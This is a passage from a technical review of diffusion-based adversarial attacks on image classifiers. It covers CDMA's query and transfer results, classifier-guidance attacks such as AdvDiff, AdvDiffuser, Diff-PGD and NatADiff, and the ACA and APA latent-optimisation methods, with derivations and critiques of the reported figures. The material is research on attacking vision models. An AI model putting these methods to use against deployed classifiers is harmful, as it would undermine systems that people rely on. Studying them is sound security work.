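| CIFAR-100, targeted | 16/255 | 74.0–83.4 | 24.29–70.17 | 1–2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, targeted | 16/255 | 78.0–85.1 | 17.80–46.04 | 1 |

The abstract reports a success rate above 99% for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but all four targeted results in the paper's table are lower.

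These rates appear to count only pictures that the victim model labelled correctly before the attack. If they counted all 1,000 pictures, every rate would be a multiple of 0.1%, but the rate for DenseNet-169 on Tiny-ImageNet is 99.83%. One failure among about 590 pictures would give that rate, and a network with a clean accuracy of 56% would label roughly that many of the 1,000 correctly.

Liu and colleagues compared CDMA with nine other query attacks. They gave the same three shadow models to the four that also use surrogates. The table shows the five competing methods with the highest average success rates for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

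| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate (%) | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | No | 96.0–98.9 | 160–225 | 126–177 |
| ODS | Yes | 97.5–99.1 | 12–29 | 10–13 |
| GFCS | Yes | 98.3–99.5 | 9–28 | 6–7 |
| CG-Attack | Yes | 96.5–98.0 | 85–102 | 1 |
| MCG-Attack | Yes | 96.9–99.1 | 75–82 | 1 |
| CDMA | Yes | 99.5–99.7 | 1.6–5.3 | 1 |

The attacks have similar success rates but differ greatly in the number of queries they need. RayS uses only the victim's labels, so its gap to CDMA mostly shows how much surrogates help. CG-Attack, which Feng, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Boosting Black-Box Attack With Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, is a closer match because it is designed to exploit mistakes that the surrogates and victim share. It also has a median of one query, so diffusion is not the only approach whose first image usually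 works. CDMA's advantage over CG-Attack is a lower mean query count, which it achieves using labels only, whereas CG-Attack also needs the victim's probabilities.

The mean and median query counts reported for GFCS are the same on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100 for all four victim models, so one set is probably a copying error.

With the tighter limit of 8/255, CDMA had the highest success rate in only 7 of the 12 combinations of dataset and victim model, but it still had the lowest mean query count in 11. The exception was Inception-v3 on CIFAR-100, where ODS averaged 18.9 queries and CDMA averaged 19.3.

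In targeted attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, CDMA succeeded about as often as the best rival attacks but needed far fewer queries. Against ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, it succeeded on 85.1% of images with an average of 18 queries, while GFCS succeeded on 84.8% with an average of 251. It is unclear how CDMA aims at a chosen label, because neither the published loss nor the sampling algorithm includes one. With 200 possible labels, a median of one query would be very unlikely unless training had already used the target label, presumably through pairs built for that label. If so, an attacker who wants a new target label might have to build new pairs and train again.

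### How the median can be 1 when the mean is above 5

The highest mean in the untargeted CIFAR-10 tests at 16/255 was 5.31 queries, against DenseNet-169. Suppose every draw for every picture succeeded with the same probability $p$. The mean number of draws would be $1/p$, so $p = 1/5.31 = 0.188$. The share of pictures that succeed within $k$ draws would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.188)^k,$$

which is 19% for one draw, 47% for three and 57% for four. The median would therefore be 4. The reported median is 1, so at least half of the pictures succeeded on the first draw, and a minority of hard pictures must have used most of the queries.

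Another test indicates how large that minority is. Liu and colleagues drew one picture per photo without consulting any victim and then checked whether it fooled the four networks. On CIFAR-10 it did so in more than 80% of cases on average, and on the other two datasets in more than 60%. If exactly 80% of the pictures succeed at once and the overall mean is 5.31, the remaining 20% need an average of

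$$\frac{5.31 - 0.8 \times 1}{0.2} \approx 22.6$$

queries each and account for about 85% of all queries. A service that cut off each user after a few queries would stop the attack only on these harder pictures.

The published mean query counts also appear to leave out pictures on which the attack failed. Against VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the attack failed on 0.54% of pictures. Counted as 1,000 queries each, these failures alone would contribute 5.4 to the mean, but the reported mean is 1.63. Including them raises it to about 7.0. Targeted attacks on the same network failed on 5.69% of pictures, and including those failures raises the mean from 27.85 to about 83. Mean query counts from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat failures the same way and use the same query limit.

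The maximum number of queries can strongly affect the mean, as the DTA results show. Liu and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. When they raised the maximum from 100 to 500 queries, the success rate rose from 75.3% to 80.6% and the mean from 4.53 to 15.43 queries, while the median stayed at 1. These figures imply that the additional 5.3% of pictures took about 170 queries each on average.

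### Transfer to other networks and pictures

Liu and colleagues also tested how well CDMA's adversarial examples transfer by generating them against ResNet-50 and applying them to the other three networks. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Limit | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 89.6 | 82.1 | 87.7 |
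| Tiny-ImageNet | 16/255 | 90.3 | 84.3 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 82.4 | 76.1 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.7 | 61.0 | 68.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8/255 | 76.4 | 68.2 | 86.5 |

On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the best rival, CG-Attack, reached 58.7% to 62.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute CDMA's lead to the fact that it learns a general transformation, whereas the other attacks fit a change to one image and one victim model. This explanation is plausible, but the rivals are query attacks rather than specialised transfer attacks.

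The choice of target models also favours CDMA. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 are larger models from the same families as the three shadow models that supplied the training pairs. Inception-v3 is from a different family, and CDMA's success rate against it is the lowest in every row. Some of the other attacks also did worst on Inception-v3, so it may be harder to transfer to. Even so, 95.2% on CIFAR-10 is a strong result against an architecture that wasn't used in training.

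The papers do not report how often images made with PGD and MI-FGSM, the white-box attacks used to make CDMA's training examples, would fool the victim if sent to it directly. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of CDMA's first-draw success comes from the diffusion model and how much from the examples it imitates. The diffusion model does clearly let the attacker produce new variants without running another gradient attack.

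AdvGAN trains its attack generator as part of a GAN (generative adversarial network), alongside a second network trained to detect the generator's output. On the first query, AdvGAN sometimes did better than CDMA. More queries raised CDMA's success rate but not AdvGAN's, because only CDMA generates a different adversarial image for each query.

Liu and colleagues also applied models trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet to four datasets not used in training: STL-10, Caltech-256, Places-365 and CelebA, which contains celebrity faces. The success rates were 94.3% to 99.7% at 8/255 and 99.4% to 100% at 16/255, with an average of 1.6 to 15.1 queries. In the journal version, they also tested the attack on two object detectors, YOLO v4 and Faster R-CNN, which locate objects as well as naming them. A single sample per image, with no queries, lowered the detectors' accuracy score by 19.8% to 33.9%.

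Liu and colleagues take the results on new datasets as strong support for the idea of two neighbouring distributions. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned a few noise patterns that disturb convolutional networks on almost any picture, in which case the noise would depend little on what the clean picture shows. Adding the noise made for one picture to another would help to distinguish these explanations. If the noise worked just as well on the second picture, CDMA would have learned general-purpose patterns rather than a translation from each clean picture to its adversarial version.

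### Training cost, image size and Vision Transformers

CDMA's query counts exclude the work of preparing the generator. The attacker must first train the shadow models, attack them on a whole training set and train the diffusion model. These experiments used the same datasets to train the shadow models and the victims, so the attacker also needs the victim's training data or something close to it. RayS needs none of this, but CDMA suits an attacker who wants to fool many networks with many images, since the same generator can be used for all of them.

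It is unclear how much computation the training took. Liu and colleagues used four A100 graphics cards and report training for 100 million epochs, or passes through the training set, with 256 pictures per update. On the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, this would mean almost 20 billion updates, which would take about six years at 100 updates per second. The 100 million figure is probably a misprint or a count of something other than epochs.

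In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to train CDMA on 224 × 224 ImageNet images and assumed that the figure of 100 million epochs was correct. One epoch took about 115 minutes on an RTX 4090, so 100 million would take roughly 22,000 years. They stopped after 100 epochs, obtained much poorer results than on the small datasets and left them out of their tables. This shows that 100 epochs were too few, but it doesn't rule out CDMA working at this image size. Their own attack, JAD, shortens training by starting from Stable Diffusion, and other query attacks use an existing generator without further training. Wang (2026), in *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, reports another label-only attack that works on ImageNet classifiers, though without a limit on pixel changes.

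CDMA's published results come from images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, whereas the DiffAttack tests used 224 × 224. The two attacks also differ in their access to the classifier they target, so their success rates cannot be used to judge which one is stronger.

The original paper did not test CDMA on Vision Transformers, but Li and colleagues later did, using the small datasets. They trained CDMA with a single surrogate, VGG-16, and attacked three transformers and three convolutional networks with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The untargeted results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

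| Victim | Type | Success rate (%) | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 99.7 | 4.1 |
| DenseNet-169 | Convolutional | 99.1 | 6.5 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 99.7 | 3.6 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 94.1 | 6.3 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 92.1 | 4.0 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 90.6 | 20.2 |

The median was 1 for all six. CDMA lost only 5 to 9 points on transformers, although its training pairs came from one convolutional network. Even so, Li and colleagues present these weaker results as a reason to prefer JAD, which learns from a convolutional network and a transformer together. CDMA lost more in targeted attacks, where it succeeded on 80% to 87% of the pictures against the convolutional networks and 80% against Swin-T, but only 61% against ViT-S and 65% against DeiT-B.

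## AdvDiff, AdvDiffuser and NatADiff: steering each denoising step with a classifier

DiffAttack optimises a single starting latent, while another design uses a classifier's gradient at every denoising step to nudge the partly denoised image towards a wrong label. Alotaibi and Ahmed use this difference to separate two classes of attack in their taxonomy. Both designs keep the diffusion model's weights fixed.

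This use of classifier guidance also follows from the ordinary attack problem, and the derivation helps to explain where such attacks go wrong.

### Adversarial pictures as samples from a product

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, start from a targeted attack. The attacker wants a picture $x'$ that stays close to the original $x$ but receives a chosen wrong label $y'$, and therefore minimises

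$$c_1 D(x, x') + c_2 J(x', y').$$

$D$ is a distance between the two pictures, $J$ is the classifier's loss for the wrong label, which falls as that label becomes more probable, and the constants set the balance. Instead of looking for a single minimum, Zhang and colleagues define a probability distribution in which better solutions are more likely:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \propto e^{-c_2 J(x', y')} \times e^{-c_1 D(x, x')}.$$

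The left factor is larger for pictures the classifier mislabels, and the right factor is larger for pictures close to the original. Suppose both constants are 1 and there are only three candidates. The untouched photo has a distance of 0 but a loss of 5, so its weight is $e^{-5} = 0.0067$. A slightly altered photo with a distance of 1 and a loss of 1 has a weight of $e^{-2} = 0.135$. A genuine picture of the wrong object, with a distance of 6 and a loss of 0, has a weight of $e^{-6} = 0.0025$. A random draw using these weights would return the altered photo about 94% of the time.

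Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker would sample from this distribution by solving the original problem with Langevin Monte Carlo, a form of gradient descent that adds random noise at each step. The reformulation is useful because the right-hand factor can be replaced. If $D$ is the squared pixel distance, that factor is a bell curve around the original image, which treats all pixel changes alike. Any other distribution centred on the original also works, and *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) notes that the choice implicitly defines the distance. Zhang and colleagues chose a diffusion model fine-tuned on the one photo under attack, so a picture counts as close if that model would plausibly generate it.

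### How the product shifts each denoising step

A diffusion sampler with random noise draws each cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $m_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The classifier factor applies to the finished picture, so Zhang and colleagues split it into $T$ equal shares, one for each denoising step. The classifier was never trained on noisy pictures, so it receives the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the clean one. Writing $c$ for the strength of the classifier factor, each step has to sample from

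$$e^{-\frac{c}{T} J(\hat{x}_0, y')} \times e^{-(x_{t-1} - m_t)^2 / 2\sigma_t^2}.$$

This is hard to sample from directly, because $J$ comes from a neural network. Near $m_t$, however, a straight line approximates $J$. Let $g = -\nabla J$ at $m_t$, the direction that makes the wrong label more probable. Up to a constant, the exponent becomes

$$\frac{c}{T}\, g\,(x_{t-1} - m_t) - \frac{(x_{t-1} - m_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} = -\frac{\big(x_{t-1} - m_t - \frac{c}{T}\sigma_t^2 g\big)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{const}.$$

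The right-hand side is again a Gaussian with the same variance, but its mean has moved to

$$m_t + \frac{c}{T}\,\sigma_t^2\, g.$$

If a pixel has a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.01, and $\frac{c}{T} g$ is 2, the new mean is 0.32. This shift of 0.02 is a fifth of the standard deviation of the step's random noise, which is 0.1. When $J$ is the cross-entropy, $g$ is the gradient of the wrong label's log-probability, as in classifier guidance.

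The factor $\sigma_t^2$ makes the guidance strongest early in denoising, when the variance is large. At that stage, $\hat{x}_0$ is also blurriest and the classifier's gradient is least informative.

The product also shows how steering can change what a picture depicts. If the classifier has learned the wrong class's features well, its factor favours images that really show that class, and the samples take on some of those features. When Zhang and colleagues sampled handwritten digits from the classifier factor alone, an ordinary network produced vague shapes, while an adversarially trained one produced clear digits.

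### Five attacks with different starting points

Zhang and colleagues built their own attack from the derivation. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) steers the generation of new images. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) alternates denoising with small pixel attacks. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduces Diff-PGD, which places the diffusion model inside an ordinary gradient attack. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) adds a text prompt that names both the true and the wrong label.

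The results below are white-box: the attacked network, which has no defence, also supplied the gradients.

| Attack | Starts from | Test pictures | White-box result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A given photo | 1,000 ImageNet photos | 84.5–91.3% success on ResNet-50 |
| AdvDiff | A label and random noise | Generated pictures, average of five runs | 99.8% success on ResNet-50 |
| AdvDiffuser | A given photo, or a label and noise | 1,000 ImageNet photos | 0.0% accuracy left on a WideResNet |
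| Diff-PGD | A given photo | 250 ImageNet photos | High success on ResNet-50, published only as a graph |
| NatADiff | Two labels and random noise | 2,000 generated pictures per run | 99.3–99.6% success on three networks |

NatADiff is the only one of these attacks designed mainly for transfer, and it uses gradients from a surrogate model. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies the other four as attacks that require the victim's gradients, whereas its own method estimates those gradients from queries.

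### AdvDiff: a new picture from a label

AdvDiff has no original photo to stay close to. In the product, the model's distribution of pictures with the correct label replaces the distance factor, so the picture must look like an example of that label, such as a mushroom.

Dai and colleagues used a pretrained latent diffusion model that takes ImageNet labels as its condition. At each step, the model denoises as usual towards the correct label, and the attack then adds

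$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, \nabla \log p(y' \mid x_{t-1}).$$

This is the shift derived above, with a strength $s$ (0.7 on ImageNet) in place of $c/T$. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they give the classifier the noisy picture itself. They found that the guidance does not work early in denoising, because the classifier cannot yet recognise anything. They suggested training a separate classifier to help.

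The other guidance term changes the initial noise. Once a picture is finished, the attack takes the classifier's gradient at that picture, adds it to the starting noise and denoises again:

$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\, \nabla_{x_0} \log p(y' \mid x_0).$$

The ImageNet tests used $a = 0.5$ and five rounds. This noise update resembles DiffAttack's search for a latent but takes less compute, because AdvDiff copies the gradient straight from the finished picture to the noise, whereas DiffAttack passes it back through every denoising step. Dai and colleagues justify the copying with a linear approximation around $x_T = x_0$. Their argument is weak because the approximation is only reliable between nearby points, and $x_T$ is close to pure noise while $x_0$ is a clean picture. The update seems to matter less in practice than guidance during denoising. That guidance already gave high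 success rates, and extra rounds lowered picture quality, so the team used few.

AdvDiff took 9.2 seconds per image, compared with 28.2 for DiffAttack and 38.6 for the AdvDiff team's own reimplementation of AdvDiffuser. The attack raised the FID from 12.3 for the model's ordinary images to 16.2.

However, its images rarely fooled other networks. Those made against ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 in 20.5% of cases, Inception-v3 in 14.9% and the transformer ViT-B in 17.8%. An untargeted version, which pushes away from the correct label instead of towards a chosen wrong one, raised these rates to 52.0%, 42.7% and 36.0%. DiffAttack also transferred less well when it targeted particular labels.

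The untargeted version also raised the FID to 22.8. Dai and colleagues explain that pushing away from a label does not follow the model's normal sampling process. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) points out that the product derivation applies only to targeted attacks.

When a picture is generated without an original photo, the only evidence of its true label is the class the model was prompted to generate, and the model may produce something else. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look for such mismatches among generated handwritten digits, 50 from AdvDiff and 50 from an older GAN-based attack. The participants reported a mismatch in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for the GAN. The team did not repeat the check on ImageNet pictures.

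### Editing a given photo

Zhang and colleagues' attack starts from a photo and requires fine-tuning the diffusion model on each one, which they acknowledge is slow. They made one adversarial example for each of 1,000 ImageNet photos without people, using ResNet-50's gradients. Raising the strength $c$ from 5 to 20 increased the success rate on ResNet-50 from 84.5% to 91.3%, and the average rate on five other undefended convolutional networks from 58.3% to 67.0%.

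The altered photos were easier to spot at the stronger setting, $c = 20$. Annotators shown each original and its altered version mistook the original for the altered photo in 31.2% of cases at $c = 5$ and 25.4% at $c = 20$. A rate of 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. NCF, an attack that changes a photo's colours, transferred better, with an average success rate of 72.9%, but fooled the annotators only 2.6% of the time.

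AdvDiffuser avoids fine-tuning by mixing the original photo back in at every step:

1. Before denoising starts, Grad-CAM computes a heat map of the regions that most support the correct label. Scaled to values between 0 and 1, the map becomes a mask $M$ over the main object.
2. The diffusion model takes one denoising step.
3. PGD changes the result slightly to raise the classifier's loss, with up to 25 small updates on ImageNet, and stops as soon as the label is wrong. The limit on this change shrinks along with the noise of the diffusion schedule, so that later denoising can smooth out visible traces.
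4. The attack combines the result with a copy of the original photo, noised to the same level:

$$x_{t-1} = M \times x^{\text{original}}_{t-1} + (1 - M) \times x^{\text{attacked}}_{t-1}.$$

AdvDiffuser leaves the object almost unchanged and makes most of its changes in the background. DiffAttack's failed masks instead kept the background and changed the object. AdvDiffuser can work under this restriction because it uses the target model's gradients. Its images transferred poorly in tests by Dai and colleagues, where those made against ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 in 18.3% of cases.

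Without a photo to edit, AdvDiffuser skips the mask and generates an image from noise. The published success rates for this mode are for attacks on an adversarially trained classifier.

AdvDiffuser reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.0%, but so did a plain pixel attack with a limit of 4/255 and GA-PGD, a version of the attack that won the 2021 competition. AdvDiffuser's images scored better than GA-PGD's on both LPIPS (0.03 against 0.27) and FID (20.9 against 38.8). On CIFAR-10, the paper lists an "attack success rate" of 0.27% for the undefended network. This is almost certainly the remaining accuracy, since the text describes success rates near 100%.

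*ScoreAdv* (2025) also alternates denoising with small adversarial changes that push the image toward a chosen wrong label. It reports higher success rates than PGD and other attacks in most of its ImageNet tests.

Diff-PGD does not steer the denoising at all. It runs the pixel attack described earlier, with its limit of 16/255, but computes the loss on a cleaned copy of the picture:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(R(x_k), y))\big).$$

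$R$ adds a little noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, using 3 steps of a 50-step schedule. Noise that $R$ would remove does not raise the loss, so the gradient favours changes that survive denoising. After ten rounds, the attacker has both $x_n$, which obeys the pixel limit but looks noisier, and the cleaned copy $R(x_n)$, which looks more natural but is not guaranteed to stay within that limit.

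According to Xue and colleagues, Diff-PGD reached a high success rate on ResNet-50 after more than five rounds, and both versions transferred better than plain PGD. The transfer test used four networks, all ResNets or wide ResNets, so it is little evidence of how well the attacks transfer to less closely related networks.

The attack has to pass the gradient back through $R$, which takes time and memory. Xue and colleagues found that they could treat the derivative of $R$ as a constant and still fool the classifier at a high rate, using half the time and a quarter of the memory. AdvDiff takes a similar shortcut when it copies a gradient to the initial noise. The shortcut is easier to justify in Diff-PGD, where the images before and after $R$ are nearly the same.

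### NatADiff: between two labels

Collins and colleagues argue that plain classifier guidance mostly amounts to adding pixel noise. An ordinary classifier has adversarial examples very close to almost every natural picture, so the guided sampler only has to move slightly to reach one. They found that pictures generated with and without this guidance barely differed, which is consistent with the guided pictures' poor transfer to other networks.

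NatADiff is designed to produce images more like natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photos that many classifiers get wrong. Classifiers often make these mistakes because of context. For example, a network that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may misclassify a shark lying on sand. NatADiff is therefore designed to add features of the wrong class while keeping the true object recognisable.

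At each step, it computes the direction in which a prompt changes the model's noise estimate. Let $v_{\text{true}}$ be that direction for the true label alone and $v_{\text{both}}$ the direction for a prompt such as "banana and burger", where burger is the true label. The new estimate is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + (1 - \mu)\,\omega\, v_{\text{true}} + \mu\,\rho\, v_{\text{both}} - s\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; g,$$

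where $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ are strengths and $g$ is the surrogate's gradient towards the wrong label, scaled to length 1. The constant $\mu$ sets how far the picture moves towards the boundary between the two labels. The tests used $\mu = 0.2$, so if $\omega$ and $\rho$ are equal, a fifth of the prompt guidance comes from the joint prompt. With $\mu = 0$, only classifier guidance of the AdvDiff kind remains.

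NatADiff also shows the surrogate several randomly transformed versions of the estimated clean picture and averages its outputs, which weakens the fragile pixel patterns that a crop or rotation would destroy. The classifier's gradient starts only at step 700 of 1,000, once there is something to recognise. At some steps the sampler also adds noise back and denoises again, so the model can repair damage from the guidance. If the surrogate still does not give the finished picture the wrong label, NatADiff raises $\mu$ and $s$ and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. One picture took about 103 seconds on an RTX 4090.

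The wrong label can be random or the one closest in meaning to the true label, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. The table averages the individual success rates that Collins and colleagues published for six undefended networks other than the surrogate, with any wrong label counted as a success. "Plain guidance" is their AdvDiff-style attack built on the same version of Stable Diffusion.

| Surrogate | NatADiff, similar label (%) | NatADiff, random label (%) | Plain guidance, similar label (%) | DiffAttack (%) |
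|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 42.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 60.2 | 46.4 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| ViT-H | 66.2 | 69.5 | 35.8 | 20.6 |

With similar labels, NatADiff beat plain guidance by 24 to 30 points. This is the fairest comparison in the table because both attacks generate new pictures with the same model, and it suggests that the added components, taken together, help. The 69.5% for ViT-H, a very large Vision Transformer, is less meaningful. Collins and colleagues report that random labels led to visible artefacts with this surrogate, which inflated the success rate. The FID was 88.0 with random labels and 53.9 with similar labels.

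NatADiff's lead over DiffAttack is less secure. Chen, Cheng and colleagues later ran both attacks on the eleven networks from the DiffAttack tests. Averaged over networks and surrogates, accuracy was 34.3% under NatADiff and 39.4% under DiffAttack, a gap of only about five points. The choice of surrogates may partly explain why Collins and colleagues found a larger lead. They used three, including Inception-v3, which had been the worst of nine for DiffAttack.

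### Why generated and edited pictures give different success rates

Collins and colleagues attribute NatADiff's lead partly to the fact that it can produce any picture that fools the surrogate, whereas DiffAttack has to stay close to one photo. This freedom helps someone who only needs a misclassified picture of a burger, but not someone who needs a classifier to mislabel one particular photo. The success rate of an attack on a fixed set of photos also includes the difficult ones, while a generator can start again from different noise.

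The two kinds of picture also differ before any attack. In the NatADiff tests, the six networks other than ResNet-50 mislabelled an average of 6.2% of the clean photos that DiffAttack started from. The published table doesn't give this figure for ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures, but it may be much higher, because their "correct" label is just the name in the prompt. ImageNet, for instance, has separate labels for the bird and the machine called a crane, and the prompt "crane" can produce either.

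The results for plain guidance also suggest that many of the pictures counted as successes would have been mislabelled anyway. Its transfer rate stayed between 36% and 39% with all three surrogates, even though Collins and colleagues describe its effect as a tiny perturbation. PGD also makes tiny perturbations, but with ResNet-50 as the surrogate it raised the six networks' error rate only from 6.2% to 7.6%.

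Suppose, for illustration, that the networks mislabel 30% of ordinary generated pictures and that these mistakes remain after the attack. NatADiff's success rate with ResNet-50 as the surrogate would then fall from 63.7% to 48% if we counted only pictures the networks would otherwise have labelled correctly. DiffAttack's would fall only from 42.3% to 38%, because the measured error rate before its attack was just 6.2%. The gap between the two would shrink from 21 points to 10.

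Even the same attack gives different results when the source pictures change. Dai and colleagues ran DiffAttack on pictures from their diffusion model instead of photos. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled ResNet-152 21.1% of the time. Collins and colleagues used the ImageNet-Compatible photos and got 52.5%. Other settings may also have differed, but the white-box rates were almost identical, at 92.8% and 92.5%.

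Dai and colleagues write that the two kinds of attack cannot be clearly compared, because a generated picture has no original to serve as ground truth. One could partly fix this by generating each picture twice from the same noise, with and without the attack, and counting only the pairs in which the target classifier labels the unattacked picture correctly. People would still have to check that the attacked picture shows what the prompt asked for.

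## ACA, APA and IDATA: stronger optimisation through the denoising process

Like DiffAttack, ACA, APA and IDATA invert a given photo, change the latent and denoise it. They differ from DiffAttack mainly in how they find the change. All three are transfer attacks tested on the ImageNet-Compatible dataset, and their success rates count every misclassified image, including the few that a network already got wrong before the attack.

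### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Let $z_T$ be the latent that the attacker changes, $z_0$ the denoised grid that the decoder turns into a picture, and $L$ the surrogate's loss. The attacker needs the gradient of $L$ with respect to $z_T$, which the chain rule splits into one factor per denoising step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0} \cdot \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1} \cdot \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2} \cdots \frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}.$$

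Computing each step factor requires a backward pass through the whole denoising network, which uses the network's internal values from the forward pass. Storing these values for every step takes memory roughly proportional to the number of steps. DiffAttack used about 12 GB for four steps and 14 GB for five. If every further step took another 2 GB, 50 steps would need about 104 GB, more than a single A100 data-centre card holds.

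A long chain also distorts the gradient. Suppose each step multiplies one component of the gradient by 0.9 and another by 1.1. After five steps, the first is at 59% of its original size and the second at 161%. After 50 steps, the first is at 0.5% and the second is 117 times its original size, so the second dominates the gradient. Rescaling the whole gradient doesn't correct this imbalance.

DiffAttack avoids both problems by inverting only a quarter of the way to pure noise. ACA replaces the chain with an approximation, one version of APA recomputes the missing values as needed, and IDATA uses denoising steps that can be reversed exactly.

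### ACA: all 50 steps and an approximate gradient

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), which is designed to change shape, texture and colour together. Earlier unrestricted attacks were usually limited to one of these, chosen in advance. ACA inverts the photo through all 50 steps of the schedule, so the attacker changes something close to pure noise, and the generator then builds the entire picture from it.

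ACA uses null-text inversion, as DiffAttack does, and denoises at Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale of 7.5. BLIP-2, a captioning model, generates the prompt. Reconstruction alone adds few errors. Ten undefended networks mislabelled an average of 6.8% of the clean photos and 7.4% of the reconstructions.

ACA then changes only the noise. Chen and colleagues left both sets of text vectors alone because the prompt carries the picture's meaning and the tuned empty prompt keeps the reconstruction accurate. The attack raises the surrogate's cross-entropy, with a small penalty for moving away from the original, and updates the change $\delta$ with momentum:

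$$g_k = g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_1}, \qquad \delta_k = \Pi\big(\delta_{k-1} + 0.04\, \text{sign}(g_k)\big).$$

$\Pi$ clips each latent value's change to at most 0.1. A value that the gradient keeps pushing in the same direction would move by 0.04 per round and reach the limit in the third of ten rounds. The limit applies to the noise, not to pixels, so it does not guarantee any limit on how much the picture changes.

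For the gradient itself, Chen and colleagues introduced what they call the skip gradient. The noising formula gives

$$z_0 = \frac{z_T - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}.$$

Treating $\epsilon$ as a constant makes the derivative of $z_0$ with respect to $z_T$ equal to $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, about 14.58 for Stable Diffusion. ACA multiplies the gradient at $z_0$ by this number and uses the result as the gradient at $z_T$, with no backward pass through the denoising network.

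The number 14.58 has no effect on the attack. The update divides the gradient by its own size and then keeps only the signs, so any positive constant would give the same result. The attack does assume that a change at one position of the noise affects the same position of the finished grid, in the same direction. AdvDiff makes much the same assumption when it copies a gradient to its starting noise. In both cases, the objection is that $\epsilon$ is not a constant, because the network estimates it from the noisy latent at every step. The true derivative mixes neighbouring positions, since the network uses the whole picture to compute each part.

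The shortcut produces a working attack. Chen and colleagues tested ACA with four surrogates against six convolutional networks and four transformers. It fooled the surrogates on 88% to 93% of pictures and the other networks on 54% to 59%. The best of eight older unrestricted attacks averaged between 36% and 42% on the other networks. None of those eight used a diffusion model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of ACA's advantage comes from its optimisation and how much from Stable Diffusion.

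The ablation covers two smaller parts of the method. With ViT-B as the surrogate, adding momentum improved transfer significantly, and a function that keeps decoded pixel values between 0 and 1 improved it further. Chen and colleagues published these results as a graph. They did not compare the skip gradient with an exact one.

ACA took about 125 seconds per picture on an A100, split almost evenly between inverting the photo and attacking it. Running the diffusion model took up nearly all of that time, and the team estimated that faster samplers could cut it to about 6 seconds. Computing the gradient directly caused the same memory overflow in *SCA* (2024), a related attack with a different inversion method.

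ACA's larger weakness is that it changes its pictures a great deal. In later measurements with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its LPIPS was about 0.37, against about 0.14 for DiffAttack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the main object sometimes changes, and suspect this is because the automatic captions describe some photos badly. The depth of the inversion is probably another cause, since DiffAttack's pictures also deteriorated when its team inverted more steps.

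### APA: preserve the photo first, then attack

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ACA, try to fix this in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. They borrow their framing from preference alignment, which tunes an image generator towards what people like. An attacker has two preferences, that the picture stay visually consistent with the original and that it fool classifiers the attacker cannot access.

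The two preferences conflict, because wrecking the picture is an easy way to get it mislabelled. Jiang and colleagues call this reward hacking. ACA combines the two in a weighted sum, and a simple example shows why the weight is hard to set. Suppose the attack maximises the classifier's loss minus $\lambda$ times the distance from the original, and it has three options:

| Picture | Classifier's loss | Distance | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 1.7 | Total at λ = 2 |
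|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slightly altered | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ruined | 8 | 5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the ruined picture scores best, and with $\lambda = 2$, the unaltered picture does. The slightly altered picture scores best only when $\lambda$ is between 1.5 and 1.9, and that range would be different for another photo.

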